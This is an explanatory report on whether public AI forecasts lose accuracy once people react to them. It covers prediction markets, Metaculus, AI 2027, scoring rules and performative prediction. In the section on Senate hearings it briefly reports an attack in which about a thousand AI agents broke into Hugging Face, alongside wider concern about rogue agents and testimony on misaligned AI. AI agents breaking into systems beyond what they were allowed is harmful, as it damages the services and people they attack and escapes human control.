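# Do public AI forecasts become less accurate once people act on them?

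## What are public AI forecasts, and how is their accuracy judged?

A public AI forecast is a published probability or date for an AI capability, event or risk. These forecasts come from volunteers on websites, traders with money at stake, AI researchers who answer questionnaires, and small teams that build models or write detailed scenarios. Officials, companies, investors and journalists now cite them. Unlike the timing of an eclipse, the course of AI depends on people who read the forecasts, and some of those people would like the published numbers to be higher or lower. Whether this makes the forecasts less accurate depends on what kind of forecasts they are and how their accuracy is judged.

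Many public AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They warn that other definitions lead to very different forecast dates.

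### The five kinds

A forecasting platform is a site where people submit probabilities without betting money; the site scores them and combines them into one figure. Metaculus is the usual reference for AI. In early December 2026, about 1,900 forecasters there gave a combined estimate of 15 April 2030 for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Six weeks earlier, the estimate was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast between March 2028 and October 2036. According to Sarma and colleagues, the site's median in 2020 was about 2070.

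In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money; Manifold uses play money. In mid-October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month and Anthropic 23% (吳, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, 2026).

In expert surveys, many researchers answer the same questions. For the best-known series, Katja Grace and colleagues ask thousands of AI researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of human labour, the 2023 median was 2116.

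Trend models extend a measured trend until it reaches a threshold. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task (in human working time) that AI systems can complete on their own, and its researchers found in 2025 that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Getting from one-hour tasks to month-long ones, about 167 working hours, takes a little over seven doublings. That would take four years and four months at the measured pace, or two years and two months if the doubling time were half as long. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on one estimated rate and on the assumption that the rate holds.

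A scenario is a forecast written as a story with dates in it. The prominent example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 and which follows AI systems as they take over AI research. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's own date had moved back to around 2030. In November 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published an update whose title again dated the "intelligence explosion" to 2027. Metaculus lists that update among the key factors moving its own AGI estimate earlier, so the five kinds of forecast are not independent of one another.

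### Wording, price and resolution

Forecasters need to know exactly what would count as the event they are predicting. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to unmask it as a machine; assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions; average 90% on a broad set of knowledge questions, with at least 75% in every subject; and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts is enough to establish that a system qualifies.

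Kalshi's contracts on AGI work differently. The trading app Solflare carries a copy of one, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, which pays out if a company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI. An announcement of "near-AGI" does not qualify. In June 2026 the price implied a 73% chance of a qualifying announcement before 2031. The Kalshi price and the Metaculus date forecast different events, because a company could build a system that meets the Metaculus criteria without calling it AGI, or announce AGI with a system that cannot assemble a model car.

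Forecasts may be inconsistent even within one site. In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question had an expected year of about 2036. A month later, Manifold's *AGI When?*, which requires only a high-quality Turing test, had an expected year of 2046. The first market requires a Turing test and three other feats, so its expected year should not be ten years earlier unless traders think the two Turing tests are vastly different. The first market is also thin, meaning it has so little money or so few traders that small bets move the price; traders had bet only about 12,000 units of play money on it.

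The method of combining individual forecasts also affects the published figure. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. Manifold shows an expected value, which is an average. Five guesses of 2028, 2029, 2030, 2035 and 2060 have a median of 2030 and an average just above 2036, so two groups with the same beliefs can report dates six years apart solely because one uses the median and the other the average.

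Market prices also need some interpretation, because the displayed probability can be the midpoint of a range of prices. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that the AI company would go public at a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion. A "Yes" share for that valuation cost 68.3 cents and a "No" share cost 37.3 cents, so the pair cost $1.056 even though only one of them would pay a dollar. The displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between 68.3 and 62.7 (a dollar minus the price of "No"), and any probability in that range was compatible with what traders were willing to do.

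Resolution is the ruling on how a question turned out, made from a source named in advance. The Kalshi contracts described in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, depend on which company leads the coding average on LiveBench, a public test of AI models, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later corrections to the table do not count, and if a company without a contract wins, all nine contracts expire worthless. In August traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median of 35.0%, slightly behind OpenAI. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* instead uses the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and, as a last resort, breaks ties by alphabetical order.

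Polymarket and Metaculus differ in who decides the outcome of a question. On Polymarket anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands unless someone disputes it within two hours by posting an equal bond. After two such disputes, holders of a separate digital token, UMA, vote on the outcome. At Metaculus only the site's administrators resolve questions. They can also rule a question "ambiguous", when nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled", when one of its assumptions has failed. In both cases, forecasts on the question are not scored. For example, the administrators ruled *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, a question about a contest based on the Turing test, ambiguous.

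### Scoring a probability

A single outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong, since an event with a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about seventy happen. Calibration takes many resolved questions to check, and it is a modest standard because a forecaster can meet it by giving the long-run average every time, without distinguishing one case from another.

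The Brier score of an individual forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Polymarket's 70% forecast that Google would finish October on top scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if Google did and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on each forecast.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table gives the scores for three probabilities the forecaster could report, and the average score the forecaster should expect from each.

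| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Forecasters get the lowest expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and reports p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from uncertainty about the event and doesn't depend on the report. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so reporting anything else makes the expected score worse. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

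Some plausible scoring rules reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. For the chance of rolling a six, an honest 17% earns 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% earns 0.80. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of that probability, which is proper, meaning that honest forecasts score best on average. Under this rule, the honest forecast averages −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54 (higher is better). The logarithm also penalizes overconfidence severely. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

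The algebra above treats q as fixed. If publishing p changes q, a proper scoring rule by itself no longer guarantees honesty.

### Why forecasts about the 2030s have no score yet

Forecasts can't be scored until their question resolves. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and is due to close on 24 December 2199. Its forecasters won't get a score until someone builds the system.

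The eventual score will be small as well. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero, which stops users from gaming questions whose only possible early resolution is "yes". But if the system arrives in April 2030, the question will have run for under ten of its 179 years, and even a forecaster who was right from the first day will keep only about a twentieth of the score. Traders who bet on distant dates have their money locked up until the contract settles. Survey respondents and scenario writers usually face no scoring rule.

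AGI's arrival will be a single event, and Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can establish calibration on something that has happened once or never. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 past predictions about AI and could not distinguish the experts' dates from those of non-experts, or from those in predictions that had already failed.

Shorter questions help somewhat. Metaculus has already resolved a question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release (it did not). A long question can also be split by year. On another Kalshi contract, as copied on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the April 2026 price implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027. If OpenAI announces nothing by the end of December, when that part settles, the Brier score for the April price would be about 0.02. This tests whether forecasters overestimated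 the near-term chance. It does not test the bulk of the forecast, which falls in the 2030s, and Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to unprecedented ones.

### What "less accurate" can mean

Suppose a platform publishes a 70% chance that attackers using AI will shut down a large hospital network within a year, and the forecast is correct when published. Hospital managers then read it and fix their systems, which lowers the real chance to 20%. If the forecast is not updated, its expected Brier score is now 0.41, worse than the 0.16 expected for a forecast of 20%.

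Other causes can produce the same 0.41. The chance may have been 20% all along, and a firm that sells security software may have bought contracts until the market price reached 70%. Or a forecaster who privately believed 20% may have published 70%, because a bold forecast that proves right wins a prize or gets on television, while one that proves wrong is soon forgotten. A researcher with only the score could not tell which of these had happened, yet they need very different remedies. Better scoring would not help in the hospital managers' case, because the forecaster there made no mistake.

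In that case, the most likely result is that no attack succeeds, the forecast scores 0.49, and the forecaster looks like an alarmist, even though the warning may have kept the hospitals open. Sarma and colleagues separate the predictive signal in forecasts from their value in helping people prepare. They note that defence planners develop responses to plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. But a forecaster whose alarm was mistaken can also claim that the warning averted a disaster. Telling the two cases apart requires finding out who acted on the forecast and estimating what would have happened if they had not.

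Influence can therefore make forecasts less accurate in three ways. First, people can react to a forecast and change the outcome, which is called reflexivity. Metaculus lists "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself" among the factors that make its AGI date more uncertain. Second, interested parties can move the published number or tamper with the event that settles the forecast. Third, platforms, employers and audiences can reward forecasters for something other than saying what they believe.

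## Which decisions have AI forecasts influenced?

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts only if somebody acts on it. Several AI forecasts have reached people in power. A US vice president has read one, and a Senate subcommittee heard another as testimony. Official decisions that would have gone differently without a forecast are much harder to find. The best evidence would be a decision-maker saying that a forecast changed their mind. A document that cites a forecast is weaker evidence, since its writers may have picked the figure to support a view they already held. A critic's assertion that a forecast shaped policy is even weaker evidence.

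### What decision-makers have said and cited

The clearest cases are decisions by private individuals. The blogger titotal, who wrote a long critique of *AI 2027*, reported seeing people base life decisions on the scenario. Examples raised in the debate that followed included saving less for a few years and putting off having children.

The closest thing to direct evidence on policy advice comes from wargames in 2024, described by Sarma and colleagues. The players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. So beliefs about timing can change what people advise, at least in an exercise with no real consequences.

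The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is another policy document that cites AI forecasts, including Metaculus, Grace's surveys and METR's trend. Its advice on using forecasts is mainly for US government agencies, Congress and the national security community. But Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates as low in robustness and advise officials to prepare for a range of scenarios. They add that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows what a decision would change. For example, an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a particular measure would change that probability.

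Companies also put forecasts into policy documents. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan, that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, was sceptical of this date and knew of no other AI company with an official AGI date. The submission shows that Anthropic wanted officials to consider the date when they wrote the plan, but not that they used it.

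Congress has heard forecasts alongside other evidence, which makes their effect hard to isolate. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate all of AI research "any year now", and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He also spent much of his five minutes on a recent attack in which about a thousand AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, spoke at the same hearing. In his account, he relied on measurements showing that Anthropic's Claude made the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026 (Hobbhahn, 2026, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*). Senators who act after that hearing could be responding to the forecast, the attack or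 the measurements.

The attack and similar incidents probably explain more of the recent activity than any forecast does. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Global News linked the bill to rogue agents in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Most of Congress did not respond even to these incidents. Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that the Senate was in recess until the middle of the month and that AI bills were not moving.

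### The reception of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has the best-documented history of any public AI forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025 with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They wrote that it was not a recommendation and that their goal was predictive accuracy, but they also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future, so they wanted readers to react from the beginning. The year in the title was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

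Within a few weeks, the AI Futures Project had counted almost a million visitors to the site, and its members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a Reboot podcast, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, objected that such a vivid and prominent prediction helps shape the future it describes. According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling forecast, one whose publication makes the event more likely, and that policy recommendations would come later. He also did not expect to influence events very much, though Huang thought he underrated his influence.

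In China, the scenario reached mainstream outlets within a day. An article on Sina Finance and The Paper included a timeline that left out every reference to China, although the original centers on a race between China and the United States. A thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views, and some contributors suspected that the scenario was meant to influence US policy. Most other Chinese posts from the first days had few readers, and the only full translation available then had 105 views.

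Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027* by May, as Axios' *First look* later noted. That month the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), and six days later released a conversation with Vance, Interesting Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance did not rule out a pause in AI development, but he worried that China would carry on and gain the advantage. Some of the scenario's supporters were delighted that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, while sceptics thought the scenario had failed to persuade him. Both readings are reasonable, because believing that AGI is close gives people a reason to slow down and also a reason to race. A year later, The Atlantic judged in *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) that it was unclear how Vance's thinking might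 translate into policy.

### Later dates, and a complaint about the newspapers

When Kokotajlo moved his forecast back to around 2030, the critic Gary Marcus took this as vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus also asserted that the United States had built its entire national AI policy around the idea of imminent AGI.

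If Krishnan felt misled by *AI 2027*, he had presumably taken it seriously, which makes this the strongest hint that the scenario affected anyone in government. But the claim that he felt misled comes from Marcus, who had criticised the scenario since it came out. Marcus names no decision that officials took because of it, and says only that, as far as he can tell, the White House takes its cues from popular podcasts. His claim that AGI was never coming in Trump's second term is also a forecast, and it will not resolve until January 2029.

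In January 2026 newspapers reported a bigger delay than Kokotajlo had announced. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the group complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared different kinds of estimate. The old figure, 2027, was a mode (the most likely year), while the new one came from running the group's latest model once with every input set to its median value, which can give a different date from the median of many simulations. The model's website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters mistook the result for Kokotajlo's view.

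The mode and median of a single forecast can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, because the first four chances add up to 50%. A journalist who printed the mode in April and the median in January would report a delay of more than three years, even though the forecaster had not changed their mind.

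Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller change than the headlines suggested. The group accepted some of the blame for the headlines because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode.

A month later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events. They estimated that progress on the measures they had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% when more data arrived in July. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. They were grading their own predictions, though these were at least specific enough to check.

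### From forecasting to campaigning

Over 2026 the group's forecast dates moved earlier again, and it began to propose policy. In *AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues described a "Plan A" in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence to 2040. In their scenario, it arrives in 2030 without that action. They called the plan a recommendation and "not a prediction", the reverse of how they had described *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. In August the AI Futures Project published proposals for US regulation. Eleven days later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said the forecast came out late partly because of work on the policy proposals.

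The table gives Kokotajlo's dates as he stated them. The milestones differ, so the rows do not form a single trend.

| Stated in | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | Median end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that could replace an AI company's software engineers | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
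| September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown |

The November change was the largest of the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a METR report influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They looked for the cause of this error in the model's inputs and structure,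 since AI forecasts can be badly wrong for reasons other than readers acting on them.

The same post called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. The forecasters are therefore trying to prevent the event they forecast, and if they succeed, the forecast will fail. Kokotajlo had proposed to the Senate cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic devote to AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. He said that if companies truly slowed down, the trend lines towards automated research would bend downwards. His own forecast of 50% for the end of 2028 would then have been too high.

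The November forecast is conditional on there being no slowdown, so it would not be scored as wrong in that case. Suppose the chance of the milestone in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 48%. If the campaign raises the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the overall chance falls to 35%, but the forecast of 60% without a slowdown is still correct. However, the condition is easily left out, as it is in the post's own title.

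A second worry is that campaigning could distort the dates, since an earlier date makes a pause sound more urgent. There is little sign of this. Kokotajlo's median moved later throughout 2025, which weakened the case for urgency and exposed him to ridicule. It had begun to move earlier again by April 2026, three months before Plan A. An unconscious pull is still possible, but the dates have not simply followed the group's political interests.

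### Company forecasts and company spending

AI companies can act on a forecast more directly, because they control the budgets that determine how fast AI advances. Sarma and colleagues estimate that large technology firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and they treat that spending as an implicit forecast. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Such spending looks like strong evidence that AGI is near, since the companies lose money if they are wrong.

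Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that the firms that spend the most money often make the boldest claims about dates, so their forecasts and their spending reinforce each other, and neither independently confirms the other. For example, an executive predicts AGI within a few years, investors pay for data centres, and analysts then count the data centres as a sign that AGI is a few years away. A firm may also spend because it fears that a rival will get there first, or because it has few attractive alternatives for so much money. Yet the review rates capital investment as a "high" robustness signal, on a scale based on how consistent and independent each signal is. The circularity they describe makes the signal less independent, which suggests a lower rating.

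This loop can also affect outside forecasters. The November update used employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and a graph from Anthropic showing how much of its research AI does. The August update added AI companies' revenue as a possible way to predict when coding would be automated. Revenue is harder to inflate than an executive's prediction, but enthusiasm about AI's future raises it by attracting customers. Sarma and colleagues caution that evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes largely from people at the leading laboratories, who have reasons to emphasise that contribution.

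Forecasters also influence each other. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecast dates, Lifland recalls that in 2024 he moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he had spent time around people who expected it sooner. Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they talk to each other.

An optimistic AI forecast may come true partly because investors believed it, since their money buys computing power and computing power improves AI. Something similar happened with Moore's law when chipmakers turned it from an observation into a target. This circularity makes the forecasts hard to check against the spending, but it doesn't show that the dates are wrong.

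Some critics go further and argue that the forecasts exist mainly to attract money and power. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, defines deep hype as promises of civilisational change so distant and uncertain that nobody can check them now. In this account, deep hype can keep attracting investment for years, whereas ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints. It also makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural choice to manage the future. Marcus makes a similar criticism of *AI 2027*, which he calls practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic.

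The criticism fits vague promises about the distant future better than it fits *AI 2027*, because the AI Futures Project put dates on its predictions and then published its errors. Belsunces Gonçalves also starts from the premise that AGI is not technically feasible, and METR's estimate that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic is evidence against that. As for marketing, the AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI companies down, though investors may still read its scenarios as a reason to buy. Both critics argue from statements and documents, and neither measures how much money or political support a forecast brought in, so the size of the effect is a matter of opinion.

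### Should weak forecasts guide decisions?

Much of titotal's critique concerns the mathematics of *AI 2027*. One of its forecasts assumed that the length of task AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Peter Johnson, another critic, found this assumption so strong that the model reached AGI within a few years even from a very low starting ability. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had modeled the trend in a quick-and-dirty way, but replied that the trend was a real possibility and that a separate forecast, which depended on it much less, had influenced its views more. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Publicity seems to have improved this forecast by attracting people who checked the model.

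Titotal concluded that nobody should popularise such forecasts, because people base serious decisions on them, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Defenders of the forecasts reply that ignoring *AI 2027* is also a bet on a model of the future, usually the unstated one in which things carry on much as before. They also argue that far more people react too little than too much, and that many of the mistakes are recoverable. For example, a computer science student who drops out to work for an AI safety charity has not lost much if AGI turns out to be thirty years away.

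The disagreement is sharpest over whether any plan suits every possible AGI date. The defenders think policy work often has no such plan, because someone who expects AGI in three years should try to influence the current administration now, while someone who expects it in thirty should spend a decade gaining expertise, and a compromise would serve both cases badly. Sarma and colleagues are more hopeful, and list investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise within government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They also describe the drawbacks of preparing too early, such as rules that favour large incumbents over start-ups and research that nobody pursues.

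A shaky forecast is good enough for the investments on that list, because they do not depend much on the date. The date matters more for a pause in frontier AI development, which would be expensive and would achieve much less if AGI is decades away. A government considering a pause needs the date to be roughly right, or needs to believe that the danger justifies the cost even at modest odds. Lifland and colleagues published a post calling for a pause, and did so quickly because of the urgency. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

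## What happens to a forecast when people react to it?

If governments paused AI development because a forecast convinced them that AGI was close, AGI would arrive later than the forecast date. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this kind of problem in 1928, when he argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, describes a reply that three scholars gave in 1954. They argued that a forecaster can allow for the reaction and publish a number that will be correct once people have responded to it. Such a number usually exists, but it is harder to find, and publishing it does not always do the most good.

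### Private and public forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he meant a false belief that leads people to act in a way that "makes the originally false conception come true", and he used a bank run as his example. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Forecasts can also be self-defeating. For example, when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

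In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) separated private predictions, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. The answer depends on the response function f, where f(p) is the true probability of an event after someone publishes a forecast of p. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people react to it, meaning f(p) = p.

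### A self-defeating forecast

Suppose a platform publishes the probability that an AI-assisted attack will black out part of a country's power grid within a year. If it published zero, nobody would prepare and the real chance would be 60%. Every ten points of published probability prompt enough preparation to cut the real chance by five points, so if the platform publishes p, the real chance is q = 0.6 − 0.5p.

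The attack happens with probability q, so the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster's choice of p affects only the first term, the error, unless people react to the forecast. In that case q depends on p, so the choice affects both terms.

Suppose that publishing a forecast p changes the chance of an event from 60% to 0.6 − 0.5p. If a forecaster correctly works out 60% in private and publishes it without allowing for the reaction, the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the expected Brier score is 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.30. The fixed point, where the published forecast equals the true chance, solves p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4. Publishing 40% improves the expected score to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

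The error from ignoring the reaction grows with the square of the reaction's strength. In this example the error term is (0.5 × 0.6)² = 0.09. If every ten published points cut the real chance by only one point, it would be (0.1 × 0.6)² = 0.0036, which is twenty-five times smaller. Forecasters can therefore usually ignore weak reactions.

In this example, the accurate forecast is less effective as a warning. Publishing 60% leaves the country with a 30% chance of a blackout, while publishing the correct 40% leaves it with a 40% chance. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post, uses this conflict to explain why climate scientists sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. It suggests they fear that predictions which account for society's response would weaken that response. The post has no data on scientists' motives, but the conflict itself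 follows from the arithmetic.

The fixed point doesn't get quite the best score either. Publishing 42.5% lowers the true chance to 38.75%, and the expected score is 0.239 instead of 0.240, because an event further from even odds is easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the fixed point usually isn't the best-scoring forecast, so proper scoring rules can give forecasters a reason to steer outcomes.

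### Chasing a moving target

A forecaster who does not know the response function could still try to reach the fixed point by publishing a forecast, working out the new chance from how people react, publishing that, and repeating the process. Starting from 60%, this gives 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and the forecasts keep getting closer to 40%. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 40% from the previous one and half as far away, because the slope of the response function is −0.5.

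In general, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope, so the distance grows if the slope is steeper than −1. Suppose people react three times as strongly, so that q = 0.9 − 1.5p, except that the chance never falls below 5%. The fixed point is now 36%, and the table starts only four points away from it.

| Publication | Mild reaction, fixed point 40% | Strong reaction, fixed point 36% |
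|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 56.3% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 5.6% |

The swings cannot grow forever, because probabilities have a minimum and a maximum. Under the strong reaction, the forecast next jumps to 81.6%, drops to 5%, and then alternates between 82.5% and 5%. A forecast of 36% published at the start would have been accurate throughout.

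Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually handle such shifts by retraining the model on the data that its last version produced, which is equivalent to republishing a forecast. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that it causes. A performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest error once its own influence is counted, like the 42.5% forecast above.

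Retraining provably converges on a single stable model if the data are not too sensitive to the model. The limit on this sensitivity is a ratio of two numbers that describe the curvature and smoothness of the error measure. For a single probability and the Brier score, the ratio is 1, so retraining converges if the slope of the response function is always between −1 and 1. Beyond that limit, retraining never settles in some cases.

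The forecaster facing the strong reaction can avoid such swings by moving only halfway to the new chance each time. The series then runs 40%, 35%, 36.25%, 35.9%, and converges. Metaculus's published median probably has some of this damping built in, since its users revise their forecasts at different times. Similarly, Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining a machine-learning model with suitable regularisation converges even when the model's influence is arbitrarily strong, provided that there is a "nonzero stable signal" to converge on. Regularisation penalises extreme settings. The guarantee concerns the direction of the signal, so it does not promise a correct probability.

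### When no forecast is correct

Some reactions leave no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays accurate once people react to it. Suppose officials act whenever the published risk of a blackout is 50% or more, and acting cuts the real risk from 70% to 10%. Every forecast of 50% or more is then too high, because the real risk falls to 10%, and every forecast below 50% is too low, because the real risk stays at 70%. If the forecast is repeatedly updated to match the real risk, it alternates between 70% and 10% indefinitely. Updating in smaller steps only makes it hover around 50%.

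The forecaster's best expected score is 0.25, which it gets by publishing exactly 50%. A person who knows nothing about the power grid and always answers 50% would do equally well. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the outcome is certain to be 0 if the forecast is at least one half and certain to be 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, although anyone who knew the forecast could predict the outcome perfectly.

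No forecast is correct in the blackout example because the response function jumps at 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument by drawing a square, with the published probability along the bottom and the true one up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The response function starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the function is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. In the blackout example, the function skips the diagonal by dropping from 70% to 10% when the published probability reaches 50%.

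When people react more gradually, a published forecast can match the probability that results from it. Suppose a hundred agencies each contribute an equal part of the protection and have their own thresholds for acting, spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The resulting probability is then roughly q = 0.7 − 0.6p, where p is the published forecast. The fixed point, where q = p, is 43.75%. Repeatedly updating and republishing the forecast converges to this value because the slope, −0.6, has a magnitude below 1.

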